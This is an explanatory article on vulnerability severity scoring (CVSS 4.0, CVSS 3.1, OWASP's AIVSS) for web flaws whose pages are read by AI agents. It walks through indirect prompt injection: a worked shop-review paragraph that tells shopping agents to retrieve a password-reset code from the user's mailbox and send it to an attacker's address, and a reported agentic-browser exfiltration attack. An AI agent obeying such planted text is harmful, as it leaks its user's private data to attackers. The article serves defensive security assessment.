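# Vulnerability severity scoring when AI agents read the affected web pages

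## How flaws are scored, and what changes when an agent reads the page

Vulnerability severity scoring means giving a security flaw a number or grade based on how much harm an attacker could do with it. Software vendors, security teams and bug bounty programmes use these grades to compare different kinds of flaws and decide which to repair first. The best-known standard is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams, maintains it and released the current version, 4.0, in November 2023.

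Many website flaws score low on severity scales because they do little harm to a person who encounters them. For example, text that an attacker inserts into a web page harms a human visitor only if the visitor believes it and acts on it. But the visitor may now be an AI agent, a model that reads content and acts through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Some agents follow instructions inserted this way. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Security practitioners disagree about whether severity scores should change as a result, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a score contains.

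### What goes into a CVSS score

An assessor does not pick the number. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the assessor chooses a value for each of eleven base metrics, and a published method turns the choices into a score. Five of the metrics concern exploitability, or how easily an attacker can use the flaw:

- attack vector: how close the attacker must be, from anywhere on the internet to physical contact
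- attack complexity: whether the attacker must defeat a built-in defence
- attack requirements: whether success depends on conditions that the attacker does not control, such as winning a race between two processes
- privileges required: what kind of account the attacker needs beforehand
- user interaction: whether somebody other than the attacker must take part

The user interaction metric matters most for the web. It is "passive" when the victim only has to view a page that already contains the malicious content, and "active" when the victim must do something specific, such as submit a particular string.

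The other six metrics record impact, meaning the loss of confidentiality (who can read data), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the service works). The assessor rates each loss as none, low or high, once for the system that contains the flaw and once for any other system the exploit harms, called a "subsequent system". A partial loss can rate high if its consequence is direct and serious, as with the theft of a single administrator's password. Assessors should trace the harm only as far as an outcome they are confident an attacker can reach.

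The conversion into a number rests on expert judgement. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the working group sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 sets and asked experts to compare their severity. It used the answers to rank the sets with Elo, the method that ranks chess players from the results of their games. Five members then marked the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, and the group averaged their marks. Scores up to 3.9 are low, those from 4.0 to 6.9 medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 high, and anything above that critical. A score of 8 therefore means that experts would usually rank the flaw as worse than one scored 4, not that it has twice the damage or likelihood. For the same reason, FIRST insists that a base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to judge risk.

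Whoever maintains the vulnerable system, or someone acting for them, sets the base values. Vendors cannot know how every customer has set up the product, so they assume the reasonable worst case. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes this as a plausible, high-impact scenario that fits how people typically deploy and attack the product, not necessarily the worst one imaginable. Much of the later argument depends on whether an agent with access to its user's mail is now a typical visitor.

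Customers are then meant to refine the score. The threat metric reflects whether attackers are known to use the flaw. Its default assumes that they are, so filling it in can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. According to FIRST, only three to five per cent of catalogued vulnerabilities have known exploits. Environmental metrics describe the customer's deployment and can raise or lower the score. In FIRST's example, a flaw that gives an attacker full control of a network device has a base score of 9.3, which falls to 8.7 if the device sits behind a firewall. Many organisations skip these steps. Christopher Turner, an adviser to the US government's National Vulnerability Database, called reliance on base metrics alone "simply incorrect" in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*.

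A low severity grade can mean a small reward or none for the researcher who reports a flaw, and a long wait for the repair. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outside researchers for the flaws they report. Someone first triages each report, which means checking that it is valid, judging how severe the flaw is and working out who must fix it. Payment usually rises with severity. Some platforms rely on CVSS, and Barlow (2025) made the case for the new version on behalf of the bounty platform Intigriti in *Adoption of CVSS v4.0 vulnerability assessment calculator*. Others use their own scales, such as Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Priority*, which has five levels. Its second lowest level is for flaws that affect single users and need interaction or significant preconditions. A company's policy may also set repair deadlines by severity, allowing days for a critical flaw and months for a low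 one. CVSS itself sets no repair deadlines, but FIRST says its readers include auditors who check organisations against PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards, and FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

### The web flaws at issue

In cross-site scripting (XSS), a more serious flaw related to those below, an attacker gets a script to run in a visitor's browser as if it came from the site. The script can read what the visitor sees on that site and act in the visitor's name. Most of the low-rated flaws let an attacker add text or links but not a working script. Self-XSS does run a script, but only in the browser of the person who entered it.

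| Flaw | Example | Why assessors usually rate it low |
|---|---|---|
| Text or HTML injection | A shop prints a customer's profile text on a public page, including any links or formatting the customer adds | No script runs, so the visitor must read the text, believe it and act on it |
| Content spoofing | A doctored link makes a bank's real website display "Your account is locked, call this number" | The victim must open the link and then make the call, and the bank's data stays untouched |
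| Open redirect | A link that begins with a shop's own address forwards the visitor to an attacker's site | The attacker still needs a convincing fake site, and the browser shows the new address |
| Self-XSS | A script runs only for the customer who pastes it into her own account settings | The attacker must talk the victim into attacking herself |
| Reflected text in error pages | A "page not found" message repeats whatever words the link contained | Only the person who opened the link sees the words, and they look out of place |

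The visitor's own judgement and the browser's same-origin policy both keep these grades down. The policy stops a page from one site from reading or changing a page from another. In an ordinary browser, an alarming sentence on a shop's page cannot fetch an account number from a bank's page. The visitor would have to copy the number across by hand.

### How text on a page becomes an action

Indirect prompt injection gets around both safeguards. An attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines the attack as an outside source directing the agent without the authority that the user has to do so. The agents at risk in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) include browsers that click through pages by themselves, chatbots with web search, and small programs that only collect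 product data from shop listings.

The attack takes four steps.

1. The agent fetches a page. Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, found two main methods: the agent's software extracts the page's underlying structure, or a vision model examines the page as it appears on screen. The first method can pick up text that the page's styling hides from people.
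2. The page's text enters the same context as the user's request. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, write the agent's history at step t as x, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, where x is the user's task, each o is something the agent has observed, such as a page, and each a is an action it has taken. The agent chooses its next action from that whole history, and has no reliable way to treat x as an order and the pages as mere information.
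3. The model may act on the planted text. A language model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Developers can train a model to favour its user's instructions, or mark outside text as data. Both make the attack harder without ruling it out.
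4. The agent's tools carry out the action. The model's output names a function, such as opening an address, typing into a field or submitting a form, and the surrounding software runs it. The result comes back as a new observation and the cycle starts again.

The harm depends far more on the agent's tools than on the page. David C puts the worst case at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. A chatbot that can only summarise might give a wrong summary. Browser agents can do much more. According to *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), a report from the security firm Trail of Bits, they have the same access to data and credentials as the user.

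The same-origin policy does little to contain them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents early that year. In their attack, a malicious page embeds a frame from another site and contains an instruction to include the frame's contents in any summary, then enter the summary in a form on the page. When the user asks for a summary, the agent sends the frame's private contents to the attacker through the form. The attack worked in full against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for the attack, so the separation between sites in those browsers depended on the agent's resistance to injection. The visitor's judgement, the other safeguard, is also weaker when an agent reads the page. Kohlbrenner told the University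 of Washington that agents remain open to attacks "that human users wouldn't fall for".

Wang and colleagues tested two web agents, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a simulated online shop and planted instructions in reviews, ratings and product details. Depending on the agent and model, between 42 and 69 per cent of these indirect attacks succeeded. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in roughly half of runs and mostly left the shopping task intact, so a user who checked only that the right item had arrived would have noticed nothing. Both models date from 2025, and the rates may not carry over to newer ones. The attacks needed no flaw in the shop, because they used only the places where customers and sellers are allowed to write.

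A harmful review can be an injection or ordinary deception, and *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) illustrates the difference with an agent shopping for headphones. A review that tells the model to ignore the user's budget and buy a $2,000 pair is an attack on the agent. Fake praise for the second-best pair within the budget is ordinary deception, which could also fool a human shopper.

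### Three roles and one example

Three parties could act against such an attack: the site owner, who runs the page with the flaw; the agent maker, who builds the agent; and the agent operator, who deploys it and decides what it may access. The operator may be a company with thousands of agents or one person who has linked a mailbox to a browser assistant. Operators are not the site owner's customers in the CVSS sense, and may never learn what score the site owner gave the flaw.

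We can compare the arguments using a single case. An online shop has a product review page where any registered user can insert unfiltered text, and anyone with an email address can register. An attacker signs up and adds a paragraph addressed to AI shopping assistants. It tells them to find the latest password-reset message in the user's mailbox before recommending a product, then open a certain web address with the code from that message added at the end. A human visitor who noticed the paragraph would probably ignore it.

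Then a shopping agent visits the page. Its user has asked it to choose a rucksack, and its operator has let it read the user's mail to track deliveries. If the model follows the paragraph's instructions, it searches the mailbox, finds the code and opens the address, and the code appears in the logs of the attacker's server. The shop has lost no data and its systems run as before. The user never saw the paragraph and may still get a good rucksack. The site owner could have filtered the text, the agent maker could have required the user's approval before the agent sent anything from the mailbox elsewhere, and the operator could have denied the agent access to the mailbox.

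What score the shop's flaw deserves is where opinion divides, and there are four main views:

- CVSS already covers the case, because a base score can include harm to subsequent systems and customers can adjust it for their own deployments.
- Scores need an added layer for agents, such as AIVSS, a system from the software security foundation OWASP that adds an amount for the agent's powers to a CVSS score.
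- The fault lies with the agent, which should not obey text from strangers, so the page's score should stay low and the agent maker should answer for the theft.
- The number matters less than the decision that follows from it, so organisations would do better with a method such as SSVC, a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a score.

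## The view that CVSS already covers the case

On the first of the four views, an agent is one more piece of software that a flawed website can harm, so the existing metrics apply. FIRST has not endorsed this argument, and its CVSS group seems to have published nothing on AI agents in 2025 or 2026. Its January 2026 guide for customers does not cover them. Neither does the summary of an October 2025 session on CVSS version 4.0 in *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025), from the CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The argument therefore depends on applying FIRST's existing rules to a kind of visitor that FIRST probably did not have in mind when it wrote them.

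### An agent as one more client

The best evidence comes from a list of examples in the version 4.0 user guide. When a flaw in a web application affects "user clients", such as browsers, FIRST counts those clients as subsequent systems. It names cross-site scripting and URL redirection (also called open redirect) as common examples, and says the harm is to the "data/behavior" of the victims' browsers. A shopping agent fetches pages for its user much as a browser does, and the planted paragraph on the review page changes its behaviour. FIRST mentions browsers only as an example of a client, so the wording easily covers an agent too.

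The same list helps explain why the score stays low for a human reader. In an example about a crashed web server, FIRST treats the effect on users as secondary and leaves it out, because users are not part of a subsequent system. By the same reasoning, a shopper who believes a fake notice and phones a fraudster is not a subsequent system, so her loss does not enter the score. An agent is software with its own settings and access, so harm to it can count, and the existing rule would then produce a higher score.

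An assessor also has to decide where the shop's system ends. FIRST defines a system as computing logic with a coherent function and set of security policies. Two components belong to the same system if one exists only to serve the other, like a database that only one smart speaker uses. A shopping agent visits many sites and follows its operator's policies, so the agent and the mailbox are both outside the shop's system. FIRST also defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a flaw that does all its damage elsewhere, so the review page would qualify even if the shop lost nothing.

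The argument also relies on environmental metrics. Each base metric has a "modified" version that a customer can use to override the vendor's value, and FIRST allows changes that raise the score. In one of its examples, a vendor assumes that an attacker needs high privileges, but the customer's installation grants administrative rights without checking who the user is. The customer raises the score by changing the privileges required from high to none. An organisation that lets agents read the affected pages could likewise raise the value for confidentiality loss in subsequent systems.

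Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, reached a similar conclusion for Intigriti about flaws in AI products themselves. Barlow separates AI security findings, many of which suit CVSS, from AI safety findings, which do not. The security example is a customer service chatbot with a tool for looking up orders. A prompt injection makes the chatbot use the tool without authorisation and return another customer's order details, which is an ordinary loss of confidentiality. A safety finding might be a model that produces hateful language on demand. The model has leaked nothing and damaged no system, and the harm to the company depends on whether the words appear in marketing for a children's book or on an internal page. Barlow argues that environmental metrics cannot fix this, because they still describe a technical flaw and do not measure lost reputation or a regulator's response. Intigriti instead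 sells a service in which it draws up a severity table with each client. OWASP goes further in its *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, the project behind AIVSS, and calls CVSS insufficient for the security of AI systems too.

Under Barlow's division, the theft of the password-reset code is a security finding. A milder version of the paragraph, telling the agent to recommend a particular rucksack, would be harder to classify, since the user gets bad advice but keeps her data. The chatbot example also differs from the shop because a single company owns the chatbot, the tool and the orders. The example supports using CVSS to score a flaw in an agent, but it does not settle whether the shop's page should receive the same score.

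### Scoring the review page

Version 3.1 of CVSS, from 2019, is convenient for a worked example because anyone can check the result by hand. Many software vendors and vulnerability registries still publish 3.1 scores, according to Kaspersky's *All about CVSS*. Version 3.1 has no separate metrics for subsequent systems. A single metric called scope records whether the harm crosses into another system's security authority, and user interaction is either "none" or "required".

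FIRST gives each value a numerical weight. As Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* sets out, the assessor then works through an impact sub-score (ISS), an impact score and an exploitability score:

- ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A), where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability
- Impact = 6.42 × ISS if the scope is unchanged
- Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵ if the scope changes
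- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope changes, then capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

When a human reads the page, the attacker works over the internet (0.85), faces no built-in defence (0.77), needs an ordinary account (0.62) and depends on a visitor (0.62). Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.62, or 2.07. The only harm is a slight loss of integrity, because the shop's page now contains text that should not be there. This loss has a weight of 0.22, so impact is 6.42 × 0.22, or 1.41. The total of 3.48 rounds up to 3.5, a low score.

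Suppose the visitor is the agent with access to its user's mail. The harm extends from the shop to the mailbox, so the scope changes, which raises the weight for an ordinary account to 0.68. Exploitability becomes 2.27. If the losses of confidentiality and integrity are both high, with a weight of 0.56 each, the ISS is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.806, and impact is 5.76. The score is 1.08 × (2.27 + 5.76) = 8.67, which rounds up to 8.7. If the assessor decides that no user takes part, the weight for user interaction rises from 0.62 to 0.85, exploitability rises to 3.11 and the score reaches 9.6, which is critical.

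The high loss of integrity needs justification, because in the example the agent only reads mail and opens a web address, and nothing in the mailbox changes. An assessor can justify the value by assuming that the attacker uses the stolen code to take over an account, or that a typical agent can send and delete mail as well as read it. Without such an assumption, the score is 6.8, or 7.7 if no user takes part. The table also includes the possibility of a low loss of both confidentiality and integrity on the visitor's side.

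| What the assessor assumes | Version 3.1 vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the paragraph | AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:R/S:U/C:N/I:L/A:N | 3.5 (low) |
| The visitor's software suffers low losses | As above, but with S:C and C:L | 5.4 (medium) |
| The agent leaks the code, and the harm stops there | AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:R/S:C/C:H/I:N/A:N | 6.8 (medium) |
| The attacker can also take over an account or alter the mailbox | AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:R/S:C/C:H/I:H/A:N | 8.7 (high) |
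| The same, but no user takes part | AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:H/A:N | 9.6 (critical) |

Most of the rise from 3.5 to 8.7 comes from the size of the losses, since the same high losses with an unchanged scope would still score 7.3. All these figures assume that the model follows the instructions in the paragraph. Attack complexity and attack requirements are the two metrics that might reflect an attack that often fails.

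The human score also depends on whether an account that attackers can create themselves counts as a required privilege. Anyone with an email address can open an account at the shop, and in the version 4.0 specification FIRST generally does not count self-service accounts as a privilege requirement if attackers can grant themselves the privileges during the attack. An assessor who applied that reading to the 3.1 formula would give the human case a medium score of 4.3 and the agent case 9.3, with user interaction still required.

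In version 4.0 the two main cases look like this:

- human reader: AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:L/UI:A/VC:N/VI:L/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N
- agent with mailbox access: AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:L/UI:P/VC:N/VI:L/VA:N/SC:H/SI:H/SA:N

The metrics that begin with V describe losses in the shop, and those that begin with S (SC, SI and SA) describe losses in subsequent systems. User interaction is active for the person, who has to decide to follow the instructions, and passive for the agent, which only has to load the page. Version 4.0 has no short formula, so assessors use FIRST's online calculator. The nearest worked example in the FIRST user guide is a MySQL flaw that also requires the attacker to have an ordinary account. It causes low losses of confidentiality and integrity in subsequent systems, requires no user interaction and scores 5.1.

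One clear advantage of CVSS 4.0 here is that its vector records the losses to both the shop and the mailbox, so a reader can see that nearly all the harm falls outside the shop. A 3.1 vector has room for only one set of losses, so the mailbox's high losses replace the shop's slight one.

### Whether an agent is a user

The difference between 8.7 and 9.6 depends entirely on the user interaction metric, and FIRST's wording supports either value. In the specification, FIRST asks whether a "human user" other than the attacker must take part, and the user guide's glossary defines a user as an authorised human person. On a literal reading, no user is involved when an agent loads a page while nobody is watching. But in the same paragraph of the specification, FIRST asks whether a "separate user (or user-initiated process)" must participate, and a shopping agent that starts work because somebody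 asked for a rucksack is such a process.

The words in brackets fit the rucksack example well, so 8.7 is the better supported of the two scores. They fit less well when an agent checks prices every night, because the person who set it up may have done so months before the attacker wrote the review. A sensible rule would be to count user interaction when the attack depends on a person starting a task, but not when the agent visits on a schedule. FIRST has not set such a rule, and the same agent may run both on request and on a schedule.

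Assessors already disagree about the user interaction metric for ordinary web flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) compares its own values with those of the organisations that register vulnerabilities. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Wordfence as of 05/20/2025* (NVD, 2025) shows that the security firm Wordfence recorded no user interaction for CVE-2023-6500, while NVD recorded it as required because the attack involved browsing, clicking a link or opening a file. For CVE-2024-6704, NVD disagreed with the original assessor about both user interaction and scope. If a flaw needs an ordinary account to exploit and causes low losses across a security boundary, changing user interaction from required to none raises its CVSS 3.1 score from 5.4 to 6.4.

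### How much harm to record in the visitor's software

Rating the loss in a subsequent system is difficult even when that system is a browser. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a developer of the open-source wiki XWiki asked colleagues how to fill in the new metrics. The developer pointed out that browsers keep web applications apart, so a script injected into the wiki either acts within the wiki or needs a second flaw in the browser. This made it hard to see what loss to record for the browser itself.

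FIRST's published examples did not clear this up. For a cross-site scripting flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, FIRST recorded low losses of confidentiality and integrity in the browser and no direct loss of confidentiality in SharePoint. Yet according to the flaw's description, attackers could read content there without authorisation and act in the victim's name. XWiki had been assuming a high impact for such flaws. The developer leaned towards copying FIRST's low values for the browser, but admitted to not understanding its assessment. The developer also asked a language model to explain the reasoning, but did not trust the answer.

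The developer's objection is weaker when the visitor is an agent. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's browser tests showed that an agent can carry text from one site to another, so the harm does extend beyond the site with the flaw. Assessors could still disagree about how severe it is. An assessor who copied FIRST's low values would score the review page 5.4. The specification rates a loss as high when the disclosed information has a "direct, serious impact", and an assessor who applied that test would probably find that a password-reset code meets it and give a score of 6.8 or more.

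Published scores for browser flaws show the same uncertainty. Two cross-site scripting flaws in SharePoint have identical one-sentence descriptions. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-20945* gives one of them 4.6 with the scope unchanged, and Intruder lists the other at 5.4 with the scope changed. Every other metric has the same value. The flaws may differ in a way the descriptions omit, but a customer reading them could not tell.

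### How far to follow the harm

Two rules in the user guide lead to different scores for the page. The first concerns software libraries, which are code that other programs build in. An assessor usually cannot know how those programs will use a library, so FIRST tells the assessor to assume the reasonable worst case and to state the assumption. For a library that converts images, the assessor assumes that programs feed it unchecked images from the internet. If the library might run with either normal or high privileges, the assessor assumes high. An assessor who applied this rule to a web page would probably assume an agent with access to its user's mail.

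The second rule concerns a web server flaw that discloses the administrator's password to anyone who sends a certain request. FIRST tells the assessor to record only a serious loss of confidentiality, because nobody has established that the attacker can reach a login prompt where the password would work. In a companion example, the attacker already has an ordinary account on the same machine and can log back in as the administrator, so the assessor also records high losses of integrity and availability. Under this rule, the mailbox belongs in the shop's score only if the assessor knows that an attacker can reach it.

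Like a library's maintainer, the owner of a web page cannot know which programs will load it. Web pages are normally open to strangers' software, so it is fair to assume that some visitors are agents. But a library becomes part of the program it harms, and FIRST expects that program's maker to rescore the flaw for the particular product. The new score may be 0 if the product never calls the faulty code. Agent makers don't build the shop's page into their products and have no reason to rescore its flaw.

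The leaked password is the closer match. The flaw gives the attacker a chance to address an agent, but what the attacker gains from it depends on a second system. The site owner does not know whether that system's model will follow the attacker's instructions or what its operator has connected to it. In that situation, FIRST advises leaving the mailbox out of the base score. The answer changes if the owner does know, for instance because the shop offers its own assistant that reads both reviews and customers' mail. FIRST's advice also matters for the stolen code. A code alone may not tell the attacker which account it opens, in which case 6.8 is easier to defend than 8.7.

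Supporters of a higher base score can point to FIRST's definition of the reasonable worst case, which covers what an experienced analyst could reasonably foresee and what would require a security team to respond. After the attacks that researchers published in 2025 and 2026, an analyst can foresee this one. Supporters can also cite FIRST's specification, which says assessors should assume that the vulnerable system has any specific configuration the attack needs. However, the vulnerable system here is the shop, and permission to read a mailbox is a setting of the agent.

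The disagreement is partly about whether the agents that visit the shop typically have mailbox access. This matters because FIRST's customer guide ties the worst case to typical deployment. Nobody at the shop can look up the answer, since the server logs may show that a visitor is automated but not which mailboxes it can open.

A site owner might try to avoid the choice by publishing two scores, one for people and one for agents. FIRST allows several base scores for a single flaw if they apply to different product versions, platforms or operating systems. The rule does not mention different kinds of visitor, so this would go beyond its wording. If an advisory gives only one score where several apply, FIRST requires the highest.

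### Scoring the page and the agent as a chain

The user guide describes another way to record a high score without giving it to the page alone. If an attack uses several flaws in sequence, the analyst can publish a score for the whole chain alongside the separate scores. FIRST's method combines the least restrictive exploitability values with the most serious impact values. In its example, one flaw lets a remote attacker run code with minor effects once a user interacts, and another gives anyone with a local account full control of the machine. The chain's score takes network access from the first flaw and high impact from the second.

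In the shop's case, the first flaw is the unfiltered review and the second is that the agent follows the instructions in it. The shop could publish 3.5 for the page and a high score for the two flaws combined, which would give readers a more accurate picture than a single number. It would not have to name an agent, because FIRST lets analysts list general types of flaw that attackers often combine with the one being scored.

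Scoring the case as a chain presents some difficulties. A chain needs two vulnerabilities, and an agent maker may regard obedience to planted text as a known limitation of language models rather than a vulnerability. Under FIRST's definition, a later exploit must also depend on the success of an earlier one, but an attacker might reach the same agent through a page of their own. The method for combining scores can also produce odd results. It uses the least restrictive value, and the agent's flaw requires no account, so the combined score omits the requirement to register with the shop, although this attacker does have to register. Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, that raises the score from 8.7 to 9.3.

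Somebody would also have to score the agent's flaw separately. FIRST distinguishes between software that receives malicious data directly from the network and software that receives it from another program. A flaw in a browser agent that fetches the review page itself would have a network attack vector. A flaw in an assistant that reads a file the user's browser has already saved would have a local attack vector and usually a lower score.

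Security records do not yet represent chains of flaws well. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Saeed Abbasi of the security firm Qualys argued that CVE information should better capture attackers' paths and the relationships between flaws. A chained score that appears only in the shop's own advisory is unlikely to reach the people who operate the agents.

### Who can adjust the score

The argument from environmental metrics has a similar problem. An agent's operator is not the shop's customer in the CVSS sense and has no vector to adjust. The shop could raise the values to account for visiting agents, but it would have to guess what permissions those agents have.

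Organisations that do receive a vector get little encouragement to raise the score. At the CVE Program workshop in October 2025, Nick Leali of Cisco said a customer guide was coming, and FIRST published one in January. All its worked examples lower the score, in one case from 9.3 to 0.1. None of them changes the values for subsequent systems, which an organisation with agents would need to raise. In the conclusion, FIRST presents lower scores as the likely result. The guide does not mention that an organisation's agents might be a reason to raise the score.

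*Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories* quotes a better precedent from FIRST's separate collection of examples. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java framework, FIRST recorded no immediate loss of confidentiality in subsequent systems. It noted that an attacker might use the compromised server to reach other systems, depending on the customer's deployment, and told customers to record any such harm in the environmental metrics.

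That approach works well when one organisation controls both the page and the agents. Suppose a company installs a wiki and lets an AI assistant with access to staff mail read it. The wiki's vendor finds a text injection flaw and gives it a low base score because the vendor doesn't know about the assistant. The company knows what the assistant can open, so under the rules of version 4.0 it can set the modified loss of confidentiality in subsequent systems to high, recalculate the score and repair the flaw sooner. No customer of the public shop controls both the page and the agents that read it.

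## The view that scores need an added layer for agents

People who hold the second view accept that CVSS can record the theft of a password-reset code. They object that it has no way to record that the theft was possible because an agent acts without asking anyone, opens its user's mail and follows instructions written in plain English. They want a second set of metrics that describes the agent and adjusts the CVSS score. The main proposal of this kind is OWASP's AIVSS.

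AIVSS is still a draft. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dated the current version to 19 March 2026. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) gave 2026 as the expected year for version 1.0, but OWASP seems to have released nothing newer by early December.

### How AIVSS works

OWASP describes an agent's powers as a "force multiplier" for an ordinary technical flaw. Its example is a SQL injection flaw, scored 8.0 under CVSS, that lets an attacker send commands to a database. OWASP treats this flaw as dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor by itself.

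The assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and then rates the agent on ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. The table also gives ratings for two possible visitors to the shop's review page, the shopping agent with access to its user's mail and a chatbot that can only summarise pages. The shopping agent's ratings assume that it acts without approval and remembers its user's tastes between sessions. Another assessor might rate either visitor differently.

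| Factor | What earns the full 1.0 | Shopping agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 1 | 0 |
| Tools | Has broad tools with high authority | 1 | 0 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive planning and tool use | 1 | 0.5 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | The same input can lead to very different actions, with weak guardrails | 1 | 0.5 |
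| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory carries over between sessions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or cross between customers' accounts | 0.5 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works in complex arrangements with other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **7.5** | **2.5** |

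The total goes into this formula:

AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

- B is the CVSS 4.0 base score.
- F is the sum of the ten factors.
- T, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical.
- M, the mitigation factor, is 1.0 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

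The term 10 − B is the gap between the flaw's CVSS score and the maximum, and the agent's powers add a share of that gap to the score. OWASP's defaults are pessimistic. T is 0.97 unless the assessor has reason to change it, because a prompt injection is usually plain language that needs no compiling, and AI tools can turn a published description into a working attack. M is 1.0 unless the assessor can demonstrate that the safeguards work.

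In the mildest of OWASP's ten worked cases, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a base score of 2.1, and the factors add up to 6.5. The adjustment for the agent is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98, which brings the total to 7.08, rounded to 7.1. This moves the score from low to high, although the assistant uses no external tools.

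The base score in that case contains a mistake. OWASP records active user interaction because the attacker must converse with the assistant, whereas FIRST's metric measures whether anyone besides the attacker takes part. Correcting the value to "none" would raise the base score, but each extra point would add only 0.37 to the final result. This damping is useful where assessors disagree about base metrics, as they often do for web flaws, though it also hides important differences between flaws.

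### The review page under AIVSS

OWASP does not accept CVSS 3.1 scores as inputs, so the example needs a version 4.0 base score. The closest of FIRST's published examples scores 5.1. One of OWASP's cases scores 5.3, and its vector differs from that of the review page with a human reader only in requiring no user interaction. A base score of 5.1 is therefore a reasonable estimate.

| Visitor | Safeguards | AIVSS score |
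|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent (F = 7.5) | Weak or none | 8.7 (high) |
| Shopping agent | Partial | 7.2 (high) |
| Shopping agent | Strong | 5.8 (medium) |
| Chatbot (F = 2.5) | Weak or none | 6.3 (medium) |
| Chatbot | Strong | 4.2 (medium) |

The scores rank the two visitors sensibly. A base score published by the shop could not rank them, because it would be the same for both. An organisation that runs several agents could use the comparison to decide which to restrict first.

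The tools factor fits the example badly, though. Under OWASP's rubric, an agent with "read-only tools" scores 0, and the shopping agent steals the code just by reading mail and opening a web address. It scores 1 in the table because access to a whole mailbox and the open web is a powerful combination. An assessor who followed the rubric literally would score it 0, lowering F to 6.5 and the overall score to 8.2.

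The score would also be 8.2 if the operator removed all the agent's tools, even though the theft would then be impossible. All ten factors have equal weight, and with a base score of 5.1 each full point adds about 0.48. So access to the mailbox counts only as much as whether the agent works alongside other agents, even though there is nothing to steal without that access.

### What the formula does to the scores

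With F at 7.5, T at its default and no mitigation, the formula reduces to 7.275 + 0.2725 × B. A base score of 2, which CVSS rates low, becomes 7.8, and a base score of 9, which CVSS rates critical, becomes 9.7. Every flaw in such an agent is therefore rated high or critical, with critical ratings starting at a base score of about 6.2.

OWASP describes the agent's powers as multiplying the harm of a flaw, but its formula adds the most to the flaws that do the least harm. Even a base score of 0, which means that the flaw does no harm, becomes 7.3, whereas a true multiplier would leave it at 0. The review page supports the argument that an agent makes the greatest difference to trivial flaws, but the formula cannot distinguish that page's flaw from those that stay trivial whoever visits, such as a misspelt error message.

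OWASP's ten worked cases show the same compression. Three are critical, three high, three medium and one low by CVSS base score, while seven are critical and three high by AIVSS. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within one severity band as equivalent, so a security team would have no guidance on which of the seven critical findings to address first.

According to OWASP, AIVSS can significantly change how an organisation ranks its flaws. This is true when the flaws affect different agents, or when the assessor rates the factors differently for each flaw. For a single agent with fixed ratings and safeguards, AIVSS ranks flaws in the same order as CVSS before rounding, but the scores fall within a narrower range.

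OWASP acknowledges that its scores are ordinal, meaning they show order but not the distance between scores, and it warns against averaging them. But the formula subtracts the CVSS score from 10, adds up ten ratings and multiplies the results, as if those distances had a fixed meaning. The CVSS input is ordinal too, because FIRST derived the CVSS 4.0 scale from experts' rankings.

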